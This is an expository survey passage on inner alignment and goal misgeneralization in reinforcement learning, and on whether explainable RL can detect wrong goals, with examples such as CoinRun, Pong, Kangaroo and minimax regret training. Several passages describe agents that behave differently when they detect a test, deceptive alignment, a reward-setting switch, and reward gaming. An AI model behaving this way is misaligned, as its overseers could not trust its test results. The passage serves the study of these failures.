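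Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, defines the term in *What is inner alignment?* through meta-learning, or learning how to learn. His agent has to work out how to do a series of tasks, such as playing unfamiliar board games. It sees what happens during each task but receives no reward. The training program calculates the reward after the task ends, then adjusts the network. To do well, the network has to represent the reward function internally and use it to judge its own progress. Inner alignment fails if this internal version doesn't match the desired reward function on a new task. For example, if players describe a new game in an unfamiliar way, the agent might misunderstand how to win and plan skilfully towards the wrong outcome.

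Leike's best experimental example is a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues. It fits his definition only loosely, because the network had no memory and couldn't learn during a task. He proposes to deal with inner failures by retraining the agent on the new tasks, using a reward function that the designers trust for those tasks. This would turn an inner problem into an outer one. The designers would need to notice that the tasks had changed and keep the agent from causing serious harm until they had retrained it.

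Some researchers who study AI modelled on the brain use "inner alignment" for agreement between an agent's learned value estimates and the rewards it receives. In this sense, an agent is inner misaligned if it predicts reward inaccurately, but greater accuracy can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the five-cell row also had a switch that let the agent set its own reward to a million. An agent that predicted reward perfectly would give the switch a far higher value than the coin. An agent that underestimated the switch's value and fetched the coin would be inner misaligned, although it did what its designers wanted.

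Alex Turner rejects the assumption that an agent should pursue reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish, for example, strengthens its ability to recognize rubbish and its tendency to seek it out, but need not give it the goal of obtaining reward. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner concludes that designers don't need an objective that would be safe for an intelligent agent to maximize. On this view, training fails if the agent's goals are harmful, even if they match the reward function exactly, and a mismatch between the two is not a failure in itself.

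Others doubt that Turner's claim about reward holds so widely. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. The answer depends on the kind of agent. The CoinRun agent fits Turner's account, since training strengthened running to the right and not a search for reward. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction would be much closer to pursuing reward.

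### Which goals agents learn

If several goals earn the same reward in training, it would be useful to know in advance which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and another 96 to reach one object and then a second. They then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

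To find out whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

A difference of 1 between the scores, for example, means that the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to make such choices in training, so they could easily have behaved erratically. However, their consistency does not show that they contained optimizers, since a fixed response to each colour and shape could also produce it.

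Shape generally affected the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. They tested only one pair of objects, while Brown and Young tested many. The networks and mazes also differed, so neither result is a reliable guide to what a new agent will prefer.

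Goals from early training often persisted. Agents that had first learned to reach one object still tended to prefer its features after training on a second object that didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents gave that feature more weight and gave much less to the second object's new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that uses an agent's training history to predict its choices with good accuracy. All of this evidence comes from small mazes, and how well the model would work for larger systems is not yet known.

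### Preventing misgeneralization through the choice of training levels

The obvious remedy for the CoinRun agent is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in it.

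This is easy when the designers suspect that the agent may go right instead of to the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a method that works when nobody knows the proxy in advance. Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, so levels that would reveal a proxy have little influence if they are rare. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 in 2% of training episodes and in cell 5 in the rest. An agent that goes to the coin has an average return of 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.8138, while an agent that goes right has 0.98 × 0.81 = 0.7938. If training stops once an agent is within 0.05 of the best possible average, it may stop at the agent that goes right.

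Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, not the network's parameters, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Minimax regret training aims to minimize the policy's highest regret across all levels. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the current agent has high regret. The agent that goes right has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 5 and a regret of 1 when the coin is in cell 1. The adversary would therefore keep putting the coin in cell 1 until the agent learned to go there.

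Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that standard training can settle on a misgeneralizing agent if the revealing levels are rare enough. It doesn't always do so, as the CoinRun result with 2% of coins shows. They also prove that an agent within a small margin ε of the best minimax regret comes within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the same levels. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level, so an agent within ε of the best minimax regret has a regret of at most ε in every level.

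Real training only approximates this. In tests on small grid worlds, agents trained by standard methods misgeneralized when revealing levels were rare. Agents trained with regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced methods worked better, but none was completely reliable. The adversary must also be able to create the revealing levels, and the reward function must be correct in them. *CoinRun* reports that an agent using a method called ACE learned to go for the coin after further training on new levels for which the designers had no rewards.

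The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It would not rule out deceptive alignment if an agent could recognize that training had ended, because the adversary could not create a situation with that cue. More varied levels might even make learned optimizers more likely, if the simple model by Hubinger and colleagues is right.

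## How explaining an agent differs from aligning its goal

Explainable reinforcement learning gives a person knowledge about an agent, while inner alignment is a property of the agent, whether or not anybody knows about it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, they found out that their agent was heading to the right, but this didn't change the agent. When they trained new agents with some of the coins in random places, those agents were more likely to learn the intended goal, although nobody understood their networks any better.

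Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the aim of interpretability research to a very accurate MRI scan of an AI model. A scan can reveal a tumour but can't remove it. Similarly, explaining an agent can reveal that its goal is misaligned but can't correct it, and an agent can be aligned even if no one has explained it.

### Different tests of success

An explanation succeeds if it helps a person understand the agent. Researchers can test this by asking the person to predict what the agent will do. They judge whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with whatever produced the decision. Inner alignment succeeds if the agent pursues the training objective in new situations as well as familiar ones, so researchers compare the agent's goal with that objective. "It goes right" is therefore a good explanation of the CoinRun agent, even though the agent is misaligned because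 it was trained to reach the coin.

Since an agent can pass either test and fail the other, there are four possible combinations:

| | Learned goal matches the training objective | Learned goal differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can explain the agent | An agent goes to the coin wherever it is, and its developer has read this rule in its decision tree | The CoinRun agent, after researchers moved the coin and saw it go right |
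| Nobody can explain the agent | An agent trained with coins in varied places goes to the coin, but nobody has examined its network | The CoinRun agent, before anyone moved the coin |

Both cells in the right-hand column describe the same agent. Learning about an agent moves it from the bottom row to the top, but only changing the agent, such as by training it further, can move it from the right-hand column to the left. Minimax regret training, for example, aims to do this without explaining the agent.

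A convincing but false explanation leaves the agent in the bottom row. Delfosse and colleagues describe a Pong agent that depended on the opponent's paddle even though its importance maps looked sensible. An agent's row also depends on what is being explained, because an engineer may be able to explain every turn an agent makes without knowing its goal.

### Why behaviour alone may not reveal the goal

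More footage of the original CoinRun levels would not have shown whether the agent was going to the coin or just going right. Let E be the set of states that somebody examines, and suppose two policies choose every action with the same probability in all of those states:

π₁(a | s) = π₂(a | s) for every action a and every state s in E

An explanation method that uses only the policies' actions in E takes a list of these states and probabilities as input. The list is the same for both policies, so the method must give the same explanation for both. If the policies have different goals, any single goal given in that explanation is wrong for at least one of them.

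Watching the agents run doesn't help if the runs stay within E. Both agents start in the same state and choose each action with the same probability, so they are equally likely to reach any given second state. The same holds for every later step, so any complete run is equally likely under both policies.

Collecting more runs doesn't help either. Suppose the coin in the five-cell row is always in cell 5, and an observer initially thinks the agent is as likely to be seeking the coin as going right. Each run changes the odds as follows:

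new odds = old odds × P(run | seeks the coin) / P(run | goes right)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds are still even after a thousand runs. The runs give the observer no reason to favour one goal, though other evidence, such as the agent's training history, may do so.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the same point about tests of language models. Two hypotheses about a model's alignment are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability. A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

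Santos-Grueiro also considers agents that respond to signs that they are being tested. Such an agent has a policy π(a | h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is a signal correlated with the test, such as a pattern in the questions. In the five-cell row, an agent might go to the coin when z indicates a test and go right otherwise. It would pass every test in which it received this signal, even if the testers moved the coin. An agent could do this without any strategy, if it had learned habits that depend on the format of the test. The testers could not tell the difference from its behaviour during the test.

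Behavioural tests are still useful. Santos-Grueiro notes that they can find failures and provide evidence that certain behaviours do not occur under the tested conditions. They are better at ruling out goals than confirming them. If the agent repeatedly runs past a coin it could easily have reached, it is probably not seeking the coin, but if it reaches the coin every time, its behaviour may be consistent with several goals.

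### Identical behaviour from different networks

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy the same expert in a game where a taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in the random numbers that started their training. A program calculated every state that each network's policy could reach and the probability of each transition, so the comparison did not depend on a sample of runs. Eighty-two of the policies behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

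The networks nevertheless differed internally. Gross and colleagues ranked the game's ten features by how much a small change in each affected a network's output. The second most influential feature was the fuel level in some networks and one of the taxi's coordinates in others.

They then gave five policies with different rankings more jobs to complete. With six jobs, three of the five still always finished, while the other two finished with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.5. With seven jobs, the five policies' probabilities of finishing ranged from 0 to 1. Identical behaviour in the original task was therefore a poor guide to behaviour in a longer one.

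Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are underdetermined when policies behave identically, because the same outcome has different, equally valid explanations. This is true if the aim is to explain only the behaviour the policies share. But each ranking describes a different network, so two rankings can differ and each still be faithful to its own network.

The experiment does not show that the policies had different goals. The networks learned by imitation, not from reward, and failing to finish a seventh job could easily be due to a lack of skill. A comparison of two networks may therefore reveal internal differences unrelated to their goals. Gross and colleagues also leave open how the differences in ranking relate to what happens when the task changes.

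### Ways around the limit, and what they cost

One way to get around this limit is to examine more states, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. This requires someone to think of the other goal the agent might have learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its goal could be to reach doors or to reach red things. Adding blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would distinguish these goals, but changing the size of the doors would not.

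An agent's behaviour in a new state can also be hard to interpret. Rachum and colleagues point out that a policy may develop arbitrary action probabilities for situations it never visits, so strange behaviour in an artificial situation may not reflect any goal. The computation needed to check every state also grows quickly. Ten numbers are enough to describe each state of the taxi game, but its full model has 72,064 states and 335,544 transitions. Even a complete check would cover only the situations included in the model.

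A readable policy makes some of this testing unnecessary because a person can see what the agent would do in states it has never reached. Marton argues that developers can detect goal misgeneralization by looking at a readable decision tree, whereas with other methods they would need external tools or complex test cases. However, a decision tree may perform worse than a network, and a tree copied from a network may not match the network's behavior.

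Researchers can also examine the network's internal computations. This requires access to the network and often a lot of work, and they still have to show that what they find affects the agent's choices. Some internal numbers are not enough to identify the agent's goal. In the five-cell row, an agent that seeks the coin and one that goes right could both have a Q-value of 0.81 for moving right from cell 2, because both learned from the same rewards. In CoinRun, an explanation based on the critic's estimates would have suggested that the agent was heading for the end wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

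### Explanations that assume the agent pursues reward

Reward decomposition uses some of these internal numbers, splitting a Q-value into parts for different kinds of reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) write in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this method "reflects the intentions of an agent". The parts produce the decision, but the designers choose their labels. For example, they call one part the coin value because training adjusted it to predict rewards from coins, even if the network calculates it from something else.

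Suppose an agent in the five-cell row estimates the coin value only from its own position. If the coin is in cell 1 and the agent is in cell 2, the estimates are still 0.81 for moving right and 0.6561 for moving left. Reward decomposition would show that the agent moves right because it expects more coin reward from that move, although the coin is one step to the left.

One could say that this agent seeks the coin's reward but is mistaken about where to find it, or that its goal is to go right. Reward decomposition has no category for going right, so it can only produce the first kind of explanation. It assumes that the agent pursues the designers' rewards, but someone worried about inner alignment wants to find out whether it does.

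Researchers sometimes make the same assumption when they test explanations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify agents' goals in Ms. Pac-Man. They define an agent's goal as the reward function it maximises, and count an answer as correct if it matches the reward function used in training. Under this rule, "reach the coin" would be the correct answer for the CoinRun agent, and "go right" would be wrong.

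The assumption is less of a problem if an agent stays in its training environment and each reward function leads to clearly different behaviour, which is what Towers and colleagues aimed for. Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man agents could get a reward of 1 for a normal pill and 20 or more for a ghost, but the agent that weighted every kind of reward equally focused on pills because there were so many. The researchers therefore examined each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games, as well as its rewards, before deciding what it preferred. This can correct a wrong guess about an agent's priorities, but it can't rule out that the agent is pursuing a proxy that coincides with the reward throughout the game.

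### Hard cases

Suppose an agent in the five-cell row consists only of a list that pairs every cell with the move "right". Anyone can explain this agent completely by reading the list. The agent does not search for anything and has no goals, so inner alignment does not apply to it under either Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition or Ngo's main definition in *Outer vs inner misalignment*.

It is always possible to invent a goal that fits an agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and note that even a bottle cap has one. The bottle cap perfectly maximises an objective that gives 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else, but this objective adds nothing to a description of the bottle cap.

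The list still sends the agent the wrong way if somebody moves the coin to cell 1. The agent's behaviour also doesn't show that it is only a list, because a large enough list could contain every move that a chess program would make, without doing any of the program's searching. So behaviour alone may not show whether the question of inner alignment arises, but a person can explain the agent either way.

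An agent can also faithfully pursue a badly written reward. In the driving simulation by Rachum and colleagues, a collision subtracts 1 from the reward, and driving at top speed earns 0.4 more per time step than driving slowly. Ignoring any reward lost after the crash, the extra reward from two and a half time steps at top speed offsets a collision. An agent that accepts some collisions to drive faster may therefore be pursuing the objective its designers gave it. If so, it is inner aligned, and the designers need to correct the reward. Reward decomposition would be useful here, because its assumption about the agent's goal would be true and the designers could see from the numbers that the reward for speed outweighs the penalty for collisions.

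A correct explanation of a single action can fit two different goals. If the agent trained on red doors turns left because a red door is on the left, a saliency map might correctly highlight the door, and a counterfactual state might correctly show that the agent would turn right if the door were on the right. Both explanations would also be true of an agent that seeks doors and of one that seeks red things. They explain well why the agent turned left, but a safety inspector still wouldn't know what it would do in a building with blue doors.

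The distinction between explaining an agent and aligning its goal is least clear for agents designed to be readable, because readability, like alignment, is a property of the agent. A decision tree is readable even if nobody reads it. Still, an agent can be readable and have the wrong goal, as "always move right" shows, or have the right goal and be impossible to read.

Readability can also help designers change the goal. Users can read the agents that Delfosse and colleagues built to see which concept to remove, but retraining an agent without that concept is what changes its behavior. The retrained agent could still learn a different proxy from the remaining concepts, even if the user understood the original fault perfectly.

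### Whether explainable reinforcement learning is alignment research

One can see XRL either as a field about transparency that alignment researchers borrow from, or as a part of alignment research. Researchers' stated aims give some support to both views.

The best argument for treating XRL as a separate field is that most of its questions would remain even if every agent had the right goal. A caregiver would still want to know why the handwashing program gave a prompt, and an engineer would still have to find a faulty sensor. Towers and colleagues describe debugging as a core application of XRL, and they assume in their test that an agent's goal is its training reward. Only three papers in the pooled surveys were about objectives.

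Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) argue that different approaches to alignment would benefit from different kinds of interpretability research. A method that helps users predict an agent's next move may be of little use to someone who wants to know its goal.

The argument for including XRL in alignment research is that an agent's behaviour in training may fit several goals. Someone checking its alignment then needs either new tests or an explanation of what is happening inside the agent. Rachum and colleagues list alignment with societal goals among the needs that drive XRL, along with diagnosing failures, maintaining trust and satisfying regulations. Delfosse and colleagues present their readable agents as a way to find and correct misaligned goals.

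Some alignment researchers want explanations for the same reason. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, describes much alignment work on reinforcement learning as speculative or based on inferences from behaviour. Its questions include whether networks contain representations of goals, and what happens inside agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal.

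*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes how explanations could make the systems people use safer. Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, suggests that developers check what an AI system has learned before releasing it. If they find a dangerous proxy, they can discard the system and train another.

Suppose developers train 100 agents, 20 of which have the wrong goal, and an audit catches 15 of those 20 without rejecting any others. They would release 85 agents, 5 of them with the wrong goal, so the share would fall from 20% to about 6%. The audit would change which agents people use without changing any agent's goal. As the post acknowledges, this depends on the system not actively deceiving the developers' tools.

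This argument is strong for explanations that can distinguish one goal from another, but it does not show that all XRL is alignment research. Moving the coin, reading a complete policy and looking for goals inside a network can all contribute to both fields. A saliency map of a single move usually contributes only to XRL, unless someone uses it to form a hypothesis about the agent's goal and tests it in situations where rival goals would lead to different actions.

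## Finding and correcting misaligned goals with readable policies

Researchers who build readable agents often claim that people can use them to find and correct a wrongly learned goal. This claim has four premises:

1. A wrong goal leaves a trace in how the agent decides, such as which inputs it uses, even when its actions look right.
2. The explanation method shows this trace.
3. A person who sees the trace recognises it as a sign of the wrong goal.
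4. The person's correction still works in new situations.

### A Pong agent that ignored the ball

Delfosse and colleagues trained their concept-bottleneck agents to play Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other player misses. A good player has to know where the ball is. Each agent receives only a list of objects and the relations between them, and chooses its actions with a decision tree that VIPER extracted from a small network.

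These agents scored an average of 17.2 (points won minus points lost), compared with 14.6 for human players. But when the researchers followed the tree's path to one of its actions, they found that the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. They ran an agent that moved at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that stays level with the opponent is therefore nearly always level with the ball too. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

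They then tested the agents in modified versions of the game. In one version, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In another, it stands still after returning the ball. They report results on a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 100:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In the original game, the tree agents scored about 107 on this scale and ordinary deep agents about 105. Both fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible.

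To correct the fault, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents averaged 17.5 points in the original game and could also play against the invisible opponent. They won by returning the ball at steep angles, where the opponent had trouble reaching it.

### What the tree showed and what the tests proved

Delfosse and colleagues formed a hypothesis from the tree and confirmed it with the modified games. A path through a tree describes only one decision, and a tree copied from a network may not match that network. The tree also describes only the agent it came from. The ordinary deep agents had different networks, so the evidence that they depended on the opponent comes from the modified games.

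The researchers had also made importance maps of the deep agents, and these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. They correctly included the opponent's paddle but were still misleading. A good player has reasons to watch all three objects, so someone looking at the maps would probably assume that the agent was following the ball and aiming past the opponent. The tree was more informative because it showed which objects the agent compared.

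Hiding the opponent is also an imperfect test, because it produces screens that the deep agents never saw in training, and unfamiliar screens can confuse a network whatever its goal. Making the opponent motionless avoids much of this problem, because every object stays visible and only the link between the opponent and the ball is broken. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that changing the opponent's behaviour also makes agents play worse.

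Delfosse and colleagues call the fault a goal misalignment, but it doesn't fit Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The Pong agents could no longer return the ball. Their goal may have been to stay level with the opponent, or it may have been to return the ball, using only the opponent's paddle to locate it. Either kind of agent would miss the ball in both modified games, so the tests can't show which goal the agents had. The experiment is good evidence that a readable policy can reveal reliance on the wrong cue, but weaker evidence that it can reveal a wrong goal.

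The test of the correction was also easier than it looks. An agent that doesn't take the opponent as an input receives the same information whether or not the opponent is visible, and the invisible opponent plays normally. Any such agent that can play the original game can therefore play the modified one. Removing that input guarantees that the agent no longer uses that cue, but the test doesn't show whether it relies on another cue that would fail elsewhere.

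Another change to the training had a similar effect. Points are rare in Pong, and an agent that moves at random takes about 2,230 steps to get its first reward. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and found that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. The new reward fixed the fault even though the original reward was correct, so the kind of fix that works is a poor guide to whether a failure was inner or outer.

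### Kangaroo and Skiing

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. She also gets points for punching monkeys, and according to Delfosse and colleagues, this earns more in total than climbing. Agents therefore tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. This is an outer alignment failure, because the agents pursued what the game rewarded, and the reward did not match the goal stated in the game's manual. Finding it hardly requires an explanation of the policy, since anyone watching the agent can see that it never goes upstairs.

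The researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the new agents completed the level every time. They also scored higher in the game, averaging 4,050 points compared with 2,777 for the tree agents trained without this reward. The earlier agents had therefore not found the best strategy even by the game's own scoring, so part of the problem may have been that training settled on punching too soon. The new agents also had a shorter list of concepts, which may account for some of the improvement.

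The program for the new reward doesn't use the joey's position. It rewards moving left on some floors, right on others, and up on all of them, which is the route to the joey in the original level. An agent trained on it could learn to follow that route instead of seeking the joey, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Completing the original level doesn't show which it learned, so the new reward may have fixed an outer alignment failure but still allow an inner one.

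Skiing is a clearer example of a correction that went wrong. The skier has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game counts the flags only at the end of the run, so agents have trouble learning that the flags matter. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The resulting agents had an average score of −6,530, compared with −23,004 for tree agents with no added rewards and −4,336 for human players. Although the first reward used only simple, readable concepts, its designers did not foresee that the agent would stop between the flags.

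### DistShift

In a small grid called DistShift, a decision tree trained directly with SYMPOL showed that an agent had learned to follow a wall instead of seeking its goal. Marton presents this as a case study in detecting goal misgeneralization and shows the agent in randomised versions of the grid before and after retraining.

If a decision tree chooses the agent's actions and none of its tests depends on where the goal is, the agent can't respond to the goal's position. This is hard to prove by watching the agent. A tree that does refer to the goal's position can still use it wrongly in some situations, so it is less safe to conclude from such a tree that the agent pursues the goal correctly.

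### Checking a learned reward through explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), use explanations to check a reward function instead of a policy. In their setting, nobody writes the reward function. A program infers it from pairs of recorded runs, each with a ranking that says which run was better. For a candidate reward function R, the probability of a ranking is

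P(run 1 above run 2) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the candidate gives to the two runs, and β sets how closely the rankings should follow these totals.

Several reward functions may fit the same rankings. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for a pedestrian walking dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. The designers want to reward stopping for pedestrians or dogs. But the recordings also fit a reward for stopping only for pedestrians with dogs, for any pedestrian but not for a dog alone, or for everything, including leaves. A car that learned the wrong reward might not stop for a stray dog.

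To find such errors, the program takes its most probable reward function and explains it in a situation from the recordings. The explanation gives the reward and a number for each feature's influence on it. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the same researchers give the following example for a car that has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs:

| Feature | Influence |
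|---|---|
| Pedestrian with dogs | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian | 0.25 |
| Dogs | 0.15 |
| Other object | 0.1 |

A tester who knows that cars should stop for dogs can see that 0.15 is too low, even if she has never thought about a dog crossing the road alone. She can then give the correct numbers or, more realistically, choose the better of two explanations that come from different candidate reward functions. The program updates its probabilities:

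P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

Here D is the set of ranked runs and C is the tester's feedback. The program discards any candidate reward function R whose explanations conflict with the feedback, because P(C | R) is then 0. The process repeats until the most probable reward function passes every check.

Mahmud and colleagues prove some results for rewards that are weighted sums of features. One kind of explanation uses the gradient, which is how much the reward changes when each feature increases slightly. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single correct explanation from the tester reveals the whole reward function. This result is of limited use, because a tester who can provide that explanation could have written the reward function herself.

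The result for comparisons is more useful. Each choice between two explanations removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices remove more than 99% of them. However, the proof assumes that the explanations are random lists of numbers, which they may not be in practice. In the experiments, the program needed 64 comparisons to reach its highest accuracy with weighted sums and 256 with neural networks.

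They tested the method on five small simulated tasks in which the recordings were misleading. In one, water always occupied the same cells, so a program could learn to avoid those cells instead of water. In another, the recordings contained no lava at all. The table gives the average reward in new versions of each task, where higher is better. The middle columns show the results of using choices between explanations.

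| Task | Ranked runs only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a driving route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Adding more ranked runs eventually stopped helping because the new runs did not contain the missing situations. Feedback on gradients gave results close to the best possible in every task except choosing a route. In the task with dogs, feedback on saliency maps was much worse than no explanations. These maps show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not whether it raises or lowers it, so a reward that encourages stopping for dogs can look the same as one that discourages it. With five features, up to 32 combinations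 of plus and minus signs would fit the same map. An explanation that leaves out the direction of an effect can therefore lead to a harmful correction.

The analysis assumes that the tester's feedback is always correct, and Mahmud and colleagues report no trials with human testers. Their 2024 paper leaves guarantees for a less accurate tester to future work. *Tell me why* (2024), which develops another way to learn from people's explanations, points out that the method works only if people can understand the features.

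The method also mainly addresses outer alignment, since it checks whether the learned reward matches what people want. An agent trained on the corrected reward could still learn to pursue a proxy instead.

### How often agents fail on easier games

Pong could be an unusual case, so Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games to find out how common such faults are. Most of the variations make the game easier. They change each game by overwriting numbers in its memory while it runs. In one variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still.

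Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of games, where an agent may do badly only because the game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore asked about 130 people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People's scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

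Deep agents did much worse on most of the variations, even after training for 200 million frames. The most robust type, IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The tree agents that Delfosse and colleagues designed were generally more robust, losing less than 30% in 9 games. Changes of colour barely affected agents that received a list of objects, but most of these agents still had trouble when the game itself worked differently.

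Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts and policies that are not aligned with the task. The shortcuts are plausible, but the scores alone don't show that the agents had the wrong goals. A variation that is easy for people may still be unfamiliar to an agent. An agent that has only practised dodging moving cars may do badly among parked ones because it lacks the skill, even if it is trying to cross the road. For each game, someone would need to check whether the agent was competently pursuing a different goal, as Langosco and colleagues did when they watched the CoinRun agent run past the coin.

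The results for tree agents are relevant to the fourth premise. Readable policies seem to transfer to new situations somewhat better than ordinary networks, but the tree agents lost 30% or more in the remaining six games. The owner of a readable policy may not have found and removed every cue that could fail.

### Dependence on people's concepts

A tree can use only the concepts that people gave it. The agents built by Delfosse and colleagues represent the screen as a list of objects, which suits Pong but leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. If one of them learned to head for a particular junction, the tree could represent this only through coordinates. The tree agents also did worse in six of nine games when the researchers removed ready-made relations, because a tree can't easily calculate a distance from two positions.

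The same dependence affects the second premise in the dog example. A tester could spot the error because "dogs" was a separate feature. If the only feature had been "pedestrian with dogs", the explanation would have had no number for dogs alone, and feedback on the explanation could not have distinguished the intended reward from the wrong one.

Choosing concepts carefully can even hide a fault. If Delfosse and colleagues had left the opponent off the list of concepts from the start, their Pong agents would never have relied on it, and the researchers would have had no reason to suspect that ordinary deep agents did.

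People also have to interpret what they read. The comparison of paddles in Pong looked wrong to the researchers because they knew the ball mattered, but someone else might have taken it for a clever way to stay opposite the opponent. The researchers understood why the strategy worked only after studying the opponent's movements. In Skiing, the path through the tree showed that the agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left flag, and Delfosse and colleagues concluded that it chose the correct action for the right reasons. One sensible path is weak evidence for this, because a large tree has many other paths that people may not have read.

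A suspicious trace may also be harmless. Gross and colleagues' taxi networks relied on different inputs but behaved identically, so someone who saw one relying heavily on an unexpected input could wrongly conclude that it had the wrong goal.

All of these examples are small. Pong has three moving objects, and the simulated tasks describe each situation with a handful of features. Delfosse and colleagues also had an almost perfect list of objects, taken from the game's memory. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents with neural networks instead of trees still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that agents can learn without exact object lists, but it is not evidence that people could still read the resulting policies, or that anyone could write a suitable list of concepts for a robot in a busy street.

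### Whether varied tests would have been enough

The tree was arguably unnecessary in Pong, because the modified games would have exposed the fault without it. Some evidence supports this. Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun agent's proxy by changing the levels, without a readable policy. Blüml and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Pong experiment, write that altering the environment is the only way to show explicitly that agents with unreadable networks rely on shortcuts. In Pong, a tester could have hidden each moving object in turn.

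However, somebody has to think of the right test. Researchers had been training deep agents on Atari games, including Pong, for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues reported the link between the opponent and the ball, which they describe as previously unknown. Trying every change also takes many more tests as the number of features grows. With 30 features, there are 30 ways to remove one and 435 ways to remove two. The tester can use a tree to find the few changes most likely to matter.

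Some tests are also impossible or dangerous, such as releasing a dog onto a road to see whether a car stops. The method developed by Mahmud and colleagues needs only situations that are already in the recordings, and the tester doesn't have to imagine the one that is missing from them. This is probably the best argument for using explanations in addition to varied tests, but it holds only if the explanation includes the relevant feature and the tester judges it correctly.

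Varied tests also have limits. Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may tune agents to a popular set of variations, which would make the set less useful for finding faults. Developers also can't always work out what to change from a low score in a modified game, although in Pong the name of the hidden object would have been a strong clue.

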